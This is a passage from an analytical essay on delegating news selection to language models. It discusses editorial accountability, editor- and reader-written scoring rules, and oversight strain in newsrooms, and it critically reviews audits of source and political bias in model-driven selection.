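If values have no common measure, it matters who chose between them and whether anyone can challenge that person. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue in *FAccT-Checked* that accountability needs identifiable agents. They review research on newsrooms and report that editorial judgement moves to language models without any explicit policy. The models are part of the everyday workflow and imitate the outlet's voice, and journalists gradually defer to them.

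Ritabrata Roy, Konina Mandal and Sakkcham Singh Parmaar, scholars and students of law in India, argue in The Free Press Journal that accountable human editors should have the final say over selecting, verifying, placing and publishing news. Their reason is that people can challenge editors and expect them to justify their decisions.

This argument rests on the idea that somebody should answer for a decision that can endanger or mislead people. To answer for it, they must be able to give their real reasons, change course when someone offers better ones, and lose something if they were badly wrong. If an AI system can't do these things, nobody answers for a decision left entirely to it.

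The Atlantic's editors publicly explained their decisions about the Signal chat story within days. When Bennett asked on PBS why the headline had changed from "war plans" to "attack plans", Goldberg said the second phrase better described a minute-by-minute account of strikes. Nieman Lab asked why he had left the chat instead of staying to learn more. Adrienne LaFrance, the executive editor, replied that he left once it became clear that the chat was real, because the discussion was so sensitive. The magazine withheld some information at the CIA's request but published the rest despite the White House's objections. Goldberg could also have lost his reputation if someone had died because of what he printed.

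Uri Gal, a business professor, wrote in the University of Sydney's *Replacing news editors with AI is a worry for misinformation* (2023) that systems like ChatGPT were "black boxes" that couldn't meaningfully explain their decisions. He also objected that they invented facts and gave inconsistent advice. All of these complaints describe the systems of that time. Models now readily produce explanations, but it is still uncertain whether a given explanation describes what actually produced the choice. Researchers may be able to settle that.

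A model can also change its answer when a user objects, but the next reader may get the old answer unless the operator changes the instruction, so persuading a model isn't like persuading an editor. A company can withdraw a model, but the model has no career, savings or freedom to lose, and better news judgement wouldn't give it these. This part of the objection is a matter of principle and applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake.

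Human editors often fall far short of The Atlantic's example. On the day of the Venezuela raid, Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that the New York Times and the Washington Post had learned of the raid shortly beforehand and held off on reporting it to avoid endangering US troops. The media watchdog FAIR points out that both papers had called the raid a surprise in their coverage. The Post declined to comment to Semafor, and neither paper replied when CJR asked about the decision.

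Joe Kahn, the executive editor of the Times, eventually gave a different account in a newsletter, in answer to a reader's question. He said the paper had no verified details of the operation and no story prepared, and had not withheld publication at the administration's request. *New York Times editor says his paper did not hold back* (Kennedy, 2026) calls the newsletter an unusually low-key forum. Kahn did acknowledge that his reporters had talked with sources about preparations for bolder action, according to TheWrap's *NY Times Didn’t Hold Maduro Capture Story at Trump Admin’s Request*. His denial and Semafor's account can't both be right about the Times, and readers have no good way to check. People can question an editor they can identify, but the editor doesn't have to answer promptly, or at all.

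Sometimes an editor's colleagues challenge a decision. In December 2025 Bari Weiss, the editor-in-chief of CBS News, pulled a 60 Minutes report on a prison in El Salvador three hours before broadcast. She told producers that it needed more reporting and a voice from the Trump administration. Sharyn Alfonsi, the correspondent, told colleagues that the decision was political. The public learned of the dispute from leaked emails, according to CJR, and many people watched the report anyway because a Canadian station already had a copy. This informal accountability depended on people inside CBS who knew what Weiss had cut and were angry about it. If software drops a story from a list of two hundred candidates, there may be no one who knows about the cut and objects to it.

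The principle that somebody must answer for what is published is also a weaker argument for human editors than it first seems, because it requires a responsible person or company but doesn't require a person to choose every story. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, a ten-point framework from 2023, makes outlets "always accountable for the content they publish", however they produce it, according to WAN-IFRA (2023). WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, took part in discussions on the charter but declined to endorse the final version because of publishers' concerns. Emilio Salmeri already accepts this kind of responsibility at Redazione Zero.

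Accepting the blame isn't enough. Stenbom Swedling wants people to keep the work of interpretation, but she sharply criticizes the standard promise of a human in the loop. She uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a worker takes the blame for a machine's errors without having had real control over them. Goldberg could answer for the Signal texts because he had read them, asked about them and spent a day deciding. The Quartz reporter with about nine minutes for each article can put their name on the work, but has little chance to do any of that.

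## The case for dividing the work between people and machines

In a middle position, people decide what makes a story important, and a machine applies their standard to far more stories than a newsroom could read. Supporters hope this will keep somebody in charge who can explain and defend the standard.

Either editors or readers can write the standard, and engineers have built and tested both kinds of system. It is harder to tell whether people stay in control once they use such tools routinely, and the evidence from newsrooms is discouraging.

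### When editors write the standard

Public broadcasters in Europe share their journalism through an exchange called A European Perspective, which receives about 2,000 new stories a day. An editor who spent three minutes on each would need 100 hours to read one day's stories. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025), who both work for the European Broadcasting Union, tested whether language models could do this first reading, judging stories by editors' values instead of clicks.

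A committee made up mostly of senior editors chose four values:

| Value | What the editors want | Reliability of the panel's average score |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Expert analysis based on facts | 0.94 |
| Cross-border relevance | Something that matters to a wider European audience | 0.89 |
| Diversity | New voices from under-reported communities | 0.79 |
| Forward-looking | Constructive approaches to problems many countries share | 0.75 |

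For each value, a guide lists five features worth one point each, so an article scores between 0 and 5. The features for in-depth analysis are verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources and broader insights. The model gets a separate prompt for each value and writes out its reasons before giving a score.

Suppose a report on the pool closure gives the vote and the savings, with sources for both figures, and quotes a councillor and a swimmer by name. It would score about 3 for in-depth analysis and might get a single point for cross-border relevance because it contains original reporting. That result makes sense for a European exchange but would serve the city's own newspaper very badly, so the newspaper would need a different scoring guide.

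Writing the rules down also exposes odd ones. For diversity, a story gets one point for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, one for a disadvantaged age group or a disability, and one for a gender or sexual minority. The other two points are for personal testimony and for explaining the group's situation. So even an excellent story about blind people can't score more than 3 unless it also focuses on a group from another of these categories. Few editors would choose that result, but anyone who reads the guide can notice it and object.

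Mel and Noir don't explain how they combine a model's four scores into one ranking, although they say editors will use the ratings as thresholds for selecting stories. Suppose one article scores 5, 5, 0 and 0, and another scores 3, 2, 2 and 2. The first wins if the system adds up the points, but only the second passes if every value needs at least a 2. Somebody has to choose the method, and that is as much an editorial decision as choosing the four values.

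Mel and Noir picked 30 articles at random, translated them into English and gave them to eight models. They also invited 30 editors to rate them, of whom 27 took part, and the panel completed about 69% of the ratings. One editor's average diversity rating was 0.18, while another's was 3.2.

The reliability figures in the table look high (1 would be perfect) because they describe the panel's average, in which individual differences partly cancel out. If *k* editors contribute to an average with reliability $r_k$, the reliability of a single editor's scores is:

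$r_1 = \dfrac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$

If the panel had ten editors (an invented number), a single editor's reliability would be about 0.62 for in-depth analysis and only 0.23 for forward-looking stories. For the vaguer values, then, the standard is the panel's collective judgment, and a model that matched it might disagree with most of the individual editors.

The best models came fairly close to the panel. Going by the paper's lists, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo each picked four of the editors' top five articles, though the paper reports this as a 75% overlap. GPT-4o and two Llama models picked three, and the other three models picked two. Five articles drawn at random would match fewer than one of the editors' picks on average, but they would match two or more about 18% of the time, so the weakest models may have done no better than chance.

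Six of the eight models also put the same article in their top five, although the editors had not. If models tend to make the same mistakes, comparing one model with another won't reveal those mistakes.

The test used only thirty articles, and all eight models are now old. Still, the results suggest that a model can apply a panel's written values well enough to produce a useful shortlist. They don't show that the shortlist would be fair, and experiments have found that instructions often fail to remove a model's biases.

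### When readers write the standard

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for Bluesky that lets each user write the rule for their own feed. Bluesky is a social network that allows outsiders to create feeds.

A user describes in ordinary words the feed they want. GPT-4o turns the description into a list of suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit, and the user can edit both. The system collects up to 100 posts from each source, and GPT-4o scores every post from 0 to 10 against the user's instructions. A post about something the user strongly prefers gets 8 to 10, and one that the user wants to see less often gets 1 or 2. The system removes posts that score 0 from the feed.

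Finally, the system ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity. It measures popularity with a small engagement formula (likes plus twice the replies plus three times the reposts), but here the user decides how much popularity counts.

In the summer of 2025, El Malki and colleagues had 15 Bluesky users try a tool that builds feeds from users' instructions. The users tried it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds in total. Seven people then compared 420 posts from these feeds with the instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant or better and found that the instructions should have excluded 7%.

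Many users liked a feed based on what they asked for rather than what they clicked on. One said they no longer had to worry that liking or replying to a post would change what they saw next. Another got articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow.

The effort was a bigger problem. Four users worked hard on their feeds and thought it was worth it, and five were satisfied after minimal changes. The remaining six were let down by their first feed, and either gave up on it or built another. One of them had asked for posts from local people. Bonsai had no location data but suggested posts anyway, and the user had to work out why the feed was poor. A reader who asked it for news of the city council could have the same experience.

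All but one of the participants were academics, and all already used Bluesky. Most people would probably put in less effort than these volunteers did.

Readers also write rules that no editor could defend as even-handed. One participant asked for sources that were "trustworthy, respectable, and neutral", then added that some liberal bias was fine but conservative outlets were not. Another thought they were always creating an echo chamber anyway, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules." A third wanted to see less of a particular conflict for their mental health, but felt it was wrong to put that in writing.

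Bluesky has since built a similar product, Attie, which its chief innovation officer, Jay Graber, describes on The Liquid Frontier as an "agentic social app and custom feed builder". A user describes the posts they want, and a coding agent builds the feed. Attie's website gives the example of a prompt for electronic music from people in the user's network, according to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*. The Next Web (2026) reported that Attie was open only to invited users at its launch in March. Neither Bonsai's small trial nor Attie's launch shows whether many people would keep writing and adjusting their own rules.

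### How authority drifts to the tool

In both systems, people are supposed to keep control because they wrote the rule. But Sorrentino and colleagues' review of 209 publications and other records suggests that newsrooms can lose that control through daily habit, without deciding to give it up.

An editor who sees that an AI system has scored a story four out of five, with a paragraph of reasons, may be inclined to accept the score. People tend to assume that a computer's output is more objective than their own opinion. The paragraph also reads like a note from a colleague and uses the outlet's own vocabulary, so the editor assumes it reflects the outlet's values. Disagreeing takes longer than accepting, because the editor has to work out what is wrong with the reasons. And if the story turns out badly, the editor can point to those reasons as a defense.

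After a few months of this, the editor mostly checks the model's choices and seldom makes their own. Sorrentino and colleagues describe this as a change from author to validator. They also cite research in which experts, including journalists, came up with fewer new ideas when they started from a machine's suggestions.

Written reasons may make the drift worse. Mel and Noir ask their models for reasons so that journalists can understand and assess the scores. But some studies in the review found that explanations made people rely more on a system whether or not it was right. An explanation that a story "serves the public interest" can reassure an editor without showing how the model reached its choice.

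The review is better at explaining how this could happen than at measuring how often it does. Much of its evidence comes from research on people and computers in general, and it acknowledges that another team might have organised the same literature differently.

The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports on three studies by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at Wharton, with 1,372 participants. People adopted an AI system's answers even when those answers were deliberately wrong, and they became more confident. Experienced editors might resist this better, but Ibrahim Shehu, the editor-in-chief of Nigeria's Media Trust Group, says many young people in his newsroom aren't thinking much because everybody wants to use the tool to get things done quickly.

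### Sources the editor never sees

Even an editor who resists all of this can judge only the material in front of them. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. They use the term "AI-mediated source horizon" for the range of sources and perspectives that reach a journalist through AI-assisted research.

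The range of sources narrows in stages. Some sources, such as a retired lifeguard who knows the pool, aren't online. An AI system can retrieve only some of those that are, and it presents only some of those it retrieves. The journalist then uses a few of these. Checking the AI system's answer for errors won't reveal the sources that were left out of it.

Yu and colleagues showed this with a German investigation into industrial use of groundwater, which anyone could read online. They asked three AI systems how long one plant's permit lasted and how much water it allowed. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered that they couldn't find the figures, and Gemini 3 gave wrong ones, 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres a year. When the researchers supplied the article's web address, all three gave the correct figures, 2042 and 1.3 million cubic metres.

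The systems could read the article but didn't find it or use it correctly on their own. A journalist who already knew about the investigation would have got the facts, but others would have had no reason to look for it, especially after Gemini's confident answer.

The journalists Yu and colleagues interviewed had run into similar gaps. One in China couldn't get her AI system to find material in Arabic about a foundation in the Middle East. When she researched a subject she had covered before, it returned only her own earlier stories. The researchers found that people mostly treated such gaps as faults to fix with a better prompt or some manual searching, and seldom asked whose views they might be missing.

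This evidence is also limited because the researchers tried only four tasks and didn't compare the AI systems with an ordinary search engine. They showed how a source can vanish, but not how often one does.

Editors have always had blind spots too. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during the 2016 Brexit referendum, told the Reuters Institute that the newsroom missed how angry half the country was because its journalists all lived inside the M25, London's orbital motorway. One of Yu and colleagues' interviewees said that journalists keep calling the same experts, and that AI tools could suggest others. But a retrieval system's omissions are harder for a newsroom to notice than the fact that everyone lives in London, because each journalist sets up their own tool and nobody else sees the results.

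A similar problem affects another popular way to divide the work, in which journalists decide what a story means and AI adapts its length, language and tone. Yu and colleagues had models rewrite 12 articles for five audiences. The versions kept the main idea but only about 75% of the information needed to understand the original, such as context and qualifications. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that figure by only about five percentage points. A short version of the pool story could easily leave out that the vote needs a second reading.

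### Too much to review

Newsrooms usually answer these worries by having a person check everything. Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for the Reuters Institute and found that human oversight was still the main safeguard almost everywhere, but that it was under strain.

Sannuta Raghu, who leads AI work at the Indian site Scroll, said editors now feel they must check AI-assisted copy much more closely than copy they would once have published comfortably, and this tires them. Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted copy its staff have to review. Annika Ruoranen, formerly of the Finnish broadcaster Yle, said the middle managers who would have to oversee AI were already overloaded with daily work.

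European law could add to the pressure for a quick check. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed or an editor controls, provided somebody holds editorial responsibility. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television, is sceptical about how the exemption will work in practice. She points out that it's very easy to end up with an almost finished article without opening the sources behind the AI-generated text. An outlet that works this way could still say that a person had reviewed the story.

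### What real control would take

To stay in control, people would need time to review the machine's choices, access to what it rejected, and the power to change the rule it follows. Most current arrangements offer at most two of these.

Editors can't read everything, but they can read a random sample of the rejected stories. Suppose the system rejects nearly all of the day's 2,000 stories, and an editor reads 40 of the rejects. If a share *p* of the rejects should have made the shortlist, the chance of finding at least one of them is:

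$1 - (1 - p)^{40}$

If 5% of the rejected stories are mistakes, the editor has an 87% chance of finding at least one that day. If only 1% are, the chance is 33% in a day but 87% over five days. Checking 40 stories a day at three minutes each takes two hours. The check depends on the editor recognising a mistake, and it wouldn't find bias that shows only as a pattern across many stories. James Fletcher of the BBC told Sharma that some biases are invisible in one text but obvious in 10,000, so somebody should also count which places, parties and kinds of people the system tends to drop.

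Sampling the candidate pool can't reveal a story that never entered it, so the newsroom also needs a list of stories from elsewhere. A reporter could research one story a week without AI and compare the sources with those the AI finds, a small version of the comparison Yu and colleagues recommend.

Finding mistakes is of little use if editors can't fix them. If the sample is full of good council stories that lost a point for lacking an expert, the editors should be able to change the guide and run last month's stories through it again. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that letting journalists approve or edit a model's output leaves them as validators, while involving them in the instructions, data and tests can give them back some authority. They add that this takes time employers rarely pay for, and can be a formality when managers have already decided.

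Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, runs a chatbot that draws on official sources and its own journalism. The outlet negotiated regular automated testing with the company that built the chatbot, and also runs its own tests every two weeks.

Money is likely to be the main obstacle. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, respondents most often judged AI's success by efficiency, with 42% reporting time saved. Two hours a day spent reading rejected stories would count against the tool on that measure.

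### No shared account of events

Feeds that follow a rule written by the reader meet one of these conditions better than most newsrooms do, because readers can change the rule whenever they like. But if everyone writes their own rule, neighbours may no longer know about the same events. A journalist at a German public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that she valued the "campfire" side of news, which gives people shared information to talk about. An editor at a commercial outlet defended "the things that everyone has to know".

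These were worries about the future, and the people who raised them had little evidence of how audiences would react. One media manager in Malaysia questioned whether a single public sphere exists. People lose a shared front page when they stop reading the local paper, but not when they move to Bonsai from an engagement-ranked feed, which is already different for each user.

The objection is strongest for news that nobody would think to request. A resident might ask for posts about music and local restaurants but not mention the swimming pool, because it has always been there. They would then learn about the vote to close it only when they went for a swim.

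Bluesky's design is a partial answer, since users can subscribe to feeds that other people have built, and a whole neighbourhood could follow one from its local paper. Yu and colleagues interviewed a manager who suggested that one in five recommended items should come from outside the user's usual interests, but a random item probably wouldn't be about the pool vote. To make sure every resident saw news of the vote, the feed would have to reserve a place for news that someone else had chosen.

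## Whether language models select news evenly when tested

Editors who give a model a scoring guide and readers who write a rule for their own feed both rely on the model to treat similar items alike. Two audits published in 2026 tested this. In one, researchers changed the outlet's name on a story and checked whether the model's choice changed. In the other, researchers gave models batches of social media posts and compared the selected posts with the whole batch. The models selected unevenly in both audits, though part of the second result may have a fairly innocent explanation.

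### One event under two names

Source preference is a model's tendency to favour an item because of the outlet named on it, with the content held constant. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* measured it in twelve models from six developers. The researchers, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, had ChatGPT write 25 pairs of short news items in which both items reported the same event in different words. One pair was about a Macklemore concert in Chicago that ended early because of rain.

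The researchers then put outlets' names on the items, using a list of 60 outlets with 20 each from the left, the centre and the right. The prompt told the model that it was a "seasoned independent news editor" and asked which item it would rather publish, going by journalistic standards. Every outlet met every other outlet equally often. An outlet's preference percentage is the share of these contests that it won:

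$P = \dfrac{\text{comparisons won}}{\text{all comparisons}}$

If outlet names made no difference, every outlet would win about half its contests, so the spread around 50% shows how much the names matter. The standard deviation was 21 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and Qwen 2.5 7B, so an outlet one standard deviation above average won about 71% of its contests, and one equally far below won about 29%.

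The researchers also asked the models which of two outlets had the higher standards, without showing any articles. For eight of the twelve models, the standard deviation was 28 or 29 points. A strict ranking of 60 outlets, in which the higher-ranked outlet is always chosen, would produce about 29, the maximum possible. These models therefore ranked outlets almost as rigidly as possible, but applied the ranking more loosely when they were shown articles.

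Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the outlets in a similar order. Some of these preferences could be sensible, because it's impossible to tell from a text alone whether its facts are true, and an editor would also trust Reuters more than an unfamiliar site.

But the models did not assess reputation very reliably. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of contests when it was labelled with its name, but in only 53% when it was labelled with its X handle. A fake outlet with a convincing name might therefore be chosen more often than a real one with an obscure handle. When the researchers replaced names with follower counts, some models favoured outlets with more followers and others favoured those with fewer. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave the year it was founded or the number of years since.

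Naming a source affects other judgements too. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* describes an experiment in which four models made 192,000 assessments of texts. Their assessments agreed more than 90% of the time when the texts had no stated source. Agreement fell substantially when the researchers attributed the texts to a person of a particular nationality or to another model.

### Three articles on one event

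Newsrooms don't choose between two ChatGPT versions of the same story, so the Max Planck team also had models pick from real articles on the 3,855 AllSides events, one each from the left, the centre and the right. The team repeated the test under several conditions:

| Condition | What the model saw | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | Titles and text only | Which articles win on content |
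| Source shown | Titles, text and outlet names | How much the names add |
| Do not be biased | The same, plus an instruction to ignore preconceptions about outlets | Whether an instruction cancels the effect |
| Label swaps | The same texts, with names exchanged between two of the three sides | Whether the choice follows the text or the name |

Suppose CNN and Fox News both covered the pool closure, and a left–right swap put CNN's name on the Fox News article. If the model picked CNN's article before the swap but picks the Fox News article after it, it is choosing by outlet name, as in the earlier test with party names on press releases.

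*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that most of the larger models relied heavily on outlet names when selecting news. Showing the names shifted selections towards left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names shifted them again. Models selected right-leaning articles more often when the articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smaller models chose more evenly, as they had with the ChatGPT stories.

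The conference abstract of *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* attributes the leftward skew to higher trust in certain sources "rather than the content itself". The full paper says more cautiously that source preferences further enhance a skew against right-leaning articles, and this version seems the better one to rely on. A newsroom could remove the skew by deleting source names if they were its only cause, but if they add to a skew already present in the choice of text, deleting them will only reduce it.

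That remaining skew may be fair, since the right-leaning articles on these events may have been less informative on average. No one rated their quality independently. The researchers also take no position on whether source preferences are desirable. But a model that selects mostly by outlet name may pass over an excellent investigation of the council because it came from an outlet with a poor reputation, even if the outlet deserves that reputation.

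The tested models were small even by the standards of the time. OpenAI's two were GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, and the largest of the others had 14.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models in this group had stronger preferences, but that trend may not hold for today's flagship models. Later training can also make a big difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 19 points on the paired stories, while a version retrained on DeepSeek's output had a standard deviation of only 4.

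### "Do not be biased"

Telling the model to ignore the names of news sources did little to reduce the bias in the AllSides test. The model was told, "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources", and was instructed to consider only whether the article was well rounded and supported by evidence. Sometimes it then chose even more articles from the left and centre.

Other instructions worked much better in a separate test, in which the same researchers had models choose among sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to choose by price. When told to choose by delivery speed, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. Models seem to follow instructions about what to look for better than instructions about what to disregard. That is mildly encouraging for the European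 broadcasters' scoring guide, which asks for things such as two named sources and never simply tells the model to be fair.

More recent models have the same problem, at least outside news. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position in the results. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas, and the models mostly agreed on which ones.

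The models' preference for certain sites often outweighed quality. In some pairs, one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, models that chose just one of them chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, they chose it 2% of the time. Both figures are medians across models and areas. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so the problem doesn't seem to be going away on its own.

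Song and colleagues also tried two instructions in shopping searches where the listings gave no price. Telling models that a website's address had nothing to do with the price changed their choices by about one percentage point. Telling them that the retailer they usually avoided was cheap reduced how often they chose the favoured retailer by 7 to 23 points. But the second instruction only offsets one prejudice with another, and the operator has to know in advance which source the model avoids. In a newsroom, it would mean telling the model that a particular outlet is reliable, whether or not that is true.

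Adding the same price to both listings also weakened the preference, by 3 to 28 points. This suggests that models use a source's name to guess at missing information. If so, news may be an especially hard case, because articles usually lack proof that they are accurate, and that proof can't simply be added the way a price can.

Another experiment shows how such a preference can develop. Song and colleagues invented retailers and trained models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the better product. In one version, a particular retailer's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that retailer in 70–75% of new pairs of equally good products. When the name appeared on the better product half the time, the models chose that retailer about half the time. The same balanced training removed most of an existing preference for Amazon.

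A model could learn in the same way that certain newspapers are usually better, and then favour them even when they aren't. The companies that train models could try the balanced version of this training with news. A newsroom that rents a model can't retrain it so easily, but it can remove the outlets' names before the model ranks anything. Hiding sources weakened the preference in both studies that tried it. An editor could then check how reliable the shortlisted outlets are.

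### Ten posts from every hundred

The other audit, *Polarization by Default*, tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from Twitter (now X), Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received the text of 100 randomly chosen posts and returned the numbers of its top ten. The models never saw any names, so removing names would not have changed the results.

The researchers wrote six instructions. Five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, attract likes and comments, inform people, or start a debate. The sixth was simply "Rank these posts." Three models, three platforms and six instructions made 54 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 100 times. The paper's figure of 540,000 is the number of posts shown to the models, which selected 54,000 of them.

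The researchers compared the selected posts with the pool. For groups of authors, they used directional bias, the same measure as in the press-release example. For scores such as polarisation, which run from 0 to 1, they subtracted the pool's average from the selection's average. To compare features with different scales, they divided that difference by the standard deviation, which gives Cohen's *d*, and then converted it:

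$R^2 = \dfrac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}$

Polarisation had the largest average R², at 0.055. That looks tiny, but solving for *d* gives a clearer idea of its size:

$d = \sqrt{\dfrac{4R^2}{1 - R^2}} = \sqrt{\dfrac{0.22}{0.945}} \approx 0.48$

The selected posts were therefore about half a standard deviation more polarised than the pool, which researchers conventionally call a medium-sized effect. The *d* is also safer to quote than the R², because the 4 in the formula is correct only for two groups of equal size, and the pool was ten times as large as the selection. With the appropriate constant, 12.1, the same difference would give an R² of only about 0.019.

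The toxicity of the selected posts depended a good deal on the instruction. When the models were told to choose posts that would attract likes and comments, Claude's selections were 0.138 more toxic than the pool and Gemini's were 0.120 more toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they were told to choose informative posts, both models' selections were about 0.1 less toxic than the pool. A company that asks a language model to select posts for engagement will probably get many of the faults of an engagement-ranked feed, even though the model has no click data.

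These results don't contradict Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots pulled simulated hardliners towards the centre. A chatbot can give moderate answers in conversation and still choose angry posts when someone asks it to build a feed.

### Polarised posts, or just news?

Some of the polarisation result may reflect a preference for news. The researchers used one language model, trained on tweets, both to score polarisation and to sort the posts by topic, and the two measures are very similar. On Twitter, the pool's average polarisation score was 0.45, and 44.6% of posts were about "news and social concern". The figures were 0.80 and 77.5% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82.3% on Reddit.

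The selections follow the same pattern. In this table, the news column is the average of the changes on the three platforms, written as a proportion:

| Instruction | Rise in polarisation score | Rise in share of news posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start a debate | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| "Rank these posts" | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Attract engagement | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Inform people | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The match suggests that the models often chose posts about immigration over posts about someone's lunch, and that the scoring system counted this as a preference for polarised content. A person who opened the feed for news might well have made the same choice.

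There is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers trained a program to predict the models' choices from all the measured features, and it relied more on polarisation than on topic. But when two measures overlap this much, such a program can weight them somewhat arbitrarily. A more informative test would look only at the news posts and check whether the models picked the more polarised ones. A newspaper would need that result before worrying too much, because nearly everything it chooses from is news.

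### Left-leaning and right-leaning authors

The political result is harder to explain away. The researchers could estimate authors' politics only on Twitter, and the averages across all models and instructions were as follows:

| Authors | Share of pool | Directional bias | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 17.9% | +9.0 points | 26.9% |
| Right-leaning | 43.4% | −4.2 points | 39.2% |
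| Unknown | 36.6% | −5.0 points | 31.6% |

In *Polarization by Default*, the models selected left-leaning authors at about one and a half times their share of the pool and right-leaning authors at about nine-tenths of theirs. That difference is substantial, but right-leaning authors were still the larger group. Their lead roughly halved, from about 26 percentage points in the pool to about 12 in the selections. The averages therefore don't support the paper's claim that the selections "systematically invert the platform's political composition". The order may have reversed under some individual instructions, but that would not make the reversal systematic.

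A preference for political news can't easily explain all of these results. Authors whose politics are unknown presumably post less about politics, so a model with that preference should select fewer of their posts and more from both left- and right-leaning authors. Instead, a smaller share of the selected posts came from right-leaning authors.

The models saw no names or profiles, so they must have responded to something in the posts, such as subject, vocabulary or tone. They may have favoured left-wing opinions, or the left-leaning authors in this sample may have written more of the kind of post that models rate highly, whatever its politics. The selected posts also tended to use longer words. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing matching left-wing and right-wing posts on the same subjects, with equally good evidence, and seeing which ones the models chose.

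The small sample is another reason for caution. The Twitter data covered only 279 authors, so a few prolific ones could have had a large effect on the totals. Two small language models estimated each author's politics from their profile and posts, and a label counted only if both estimates agreed. All 18 combinations of model and instruction on Twitter drew on the same 5,000 posts. The agreement between them is good evidence that the models behave alike, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for other authors.

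The wording of the instruction also changed the political balance. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 points when the researchers asked for debate, and almost nothing when they asked for posts that would go viral. The researchers conclude that better prompts are not enough to make selection fair to different groups of authors. Their figures suggest that prompts can help more than this conclusion implies, but a newsroom would have to ask for viral posts to get the most even result.

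Right-leaning authors lost the most, 12.4 points, when the instruction asked for "informative and educational" posts. This is the most worrying figure in the audit for anyone planning an AI editor, because a responsible newsroom would give a similar instruction.

### "Rank these posts"

The bare instruction produced one of the strongest slants, even though it doesn't mention debate, popularity or any other goal. On Twitter, news and social concern rose from about 41% of the posts to 77%, while posts about daily life fell from 29% to 5–6%. Left-leaning authors gained 14.4 points.

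A model needs some standard to put a hundred posts in order, and if the operator doesn't provide one, it uses whatever it picked up in training. The full prompt did include a small hint, an instruction after the list of posts to rank them "from most to least relevant", but it didn't specify relevant to whom or for what. The models apparently treated relevance as something like newsworthiness.

That is a defensible choice for a news site, but a poor one for someone who joined Twitter to follow their friends. Either way, the operator would have made an editorial decision without writing it down. Leaving the instruction out clearly doesn't make the selection neutral, whether or not any instruction could. A newsroom should at least run the same posts through several wordings of the instruction and see what changes.

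The test was also simpler than a real feed. The researchers cut every post to 200 characters, about two sentences, so the models judged longer posts by their openings. This could matter a great deal on Reddit, where people often explain themselves at length. The models also had no information about likes, replies or the user, which a company like X can give its ranking system. Such information might reduce the biases or make them worse. All three models have since been superseded, and we can't tell from the audit what their successors would choose.

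### Compared with people

Neither team asked human editors to choose from the same material, so the audits don't show whether replacing an editor with a model would make a newsroom more or less even-handed. Editors might also prefer the article labelled Reuters, or find the left-leaning posts more informative. The study of Austrian press releases found that editors favoured their readers' parties, but its results aren't comparable with the 9-point bias on Twitter.

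The European Broadcasting Union's experiment comes closer, since editors and models rated the same 30 articles. But it measured how well the models matched the editors' values, so a model that perfectly copied a slanted panel of editors would have scored highest.

In the Amazon test, the models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon's own system for choosing a default seller, which strongly favoured offers that Amazon sold or shipped. The researchers note that people in an earlier study had departed from Amazon's choices in much the same way. A language model's choices can therefore be closer to what users want than those of the algorithm it replaces, at least when users are buying something. This fits the argument that the case for machine curation is strongest when the alternative is an existing feed.

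A direct comparison of how editors and a model select news would be fairly cheap to run. It could use the earlier example of 200 press releases, 50 from each of four parties, from which an editor selects 20. Half the editors would see the real party names, and the other half would see the names swapped. Each editor would choose only once, so none would notice the swap. The model would select from both versions.

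One editor's selection would be very weak evidence, because even somebody who picked at random would often be 9 points above or below Party A's fair share of 25%. With 20 editors in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups would fall to about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a bias the size of the one on Twitter. The European broadcasters found 27 editors willing to rate articles, so finding 40 should be possible.

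## Whether there is a neutral way to weigh opposing worldviews

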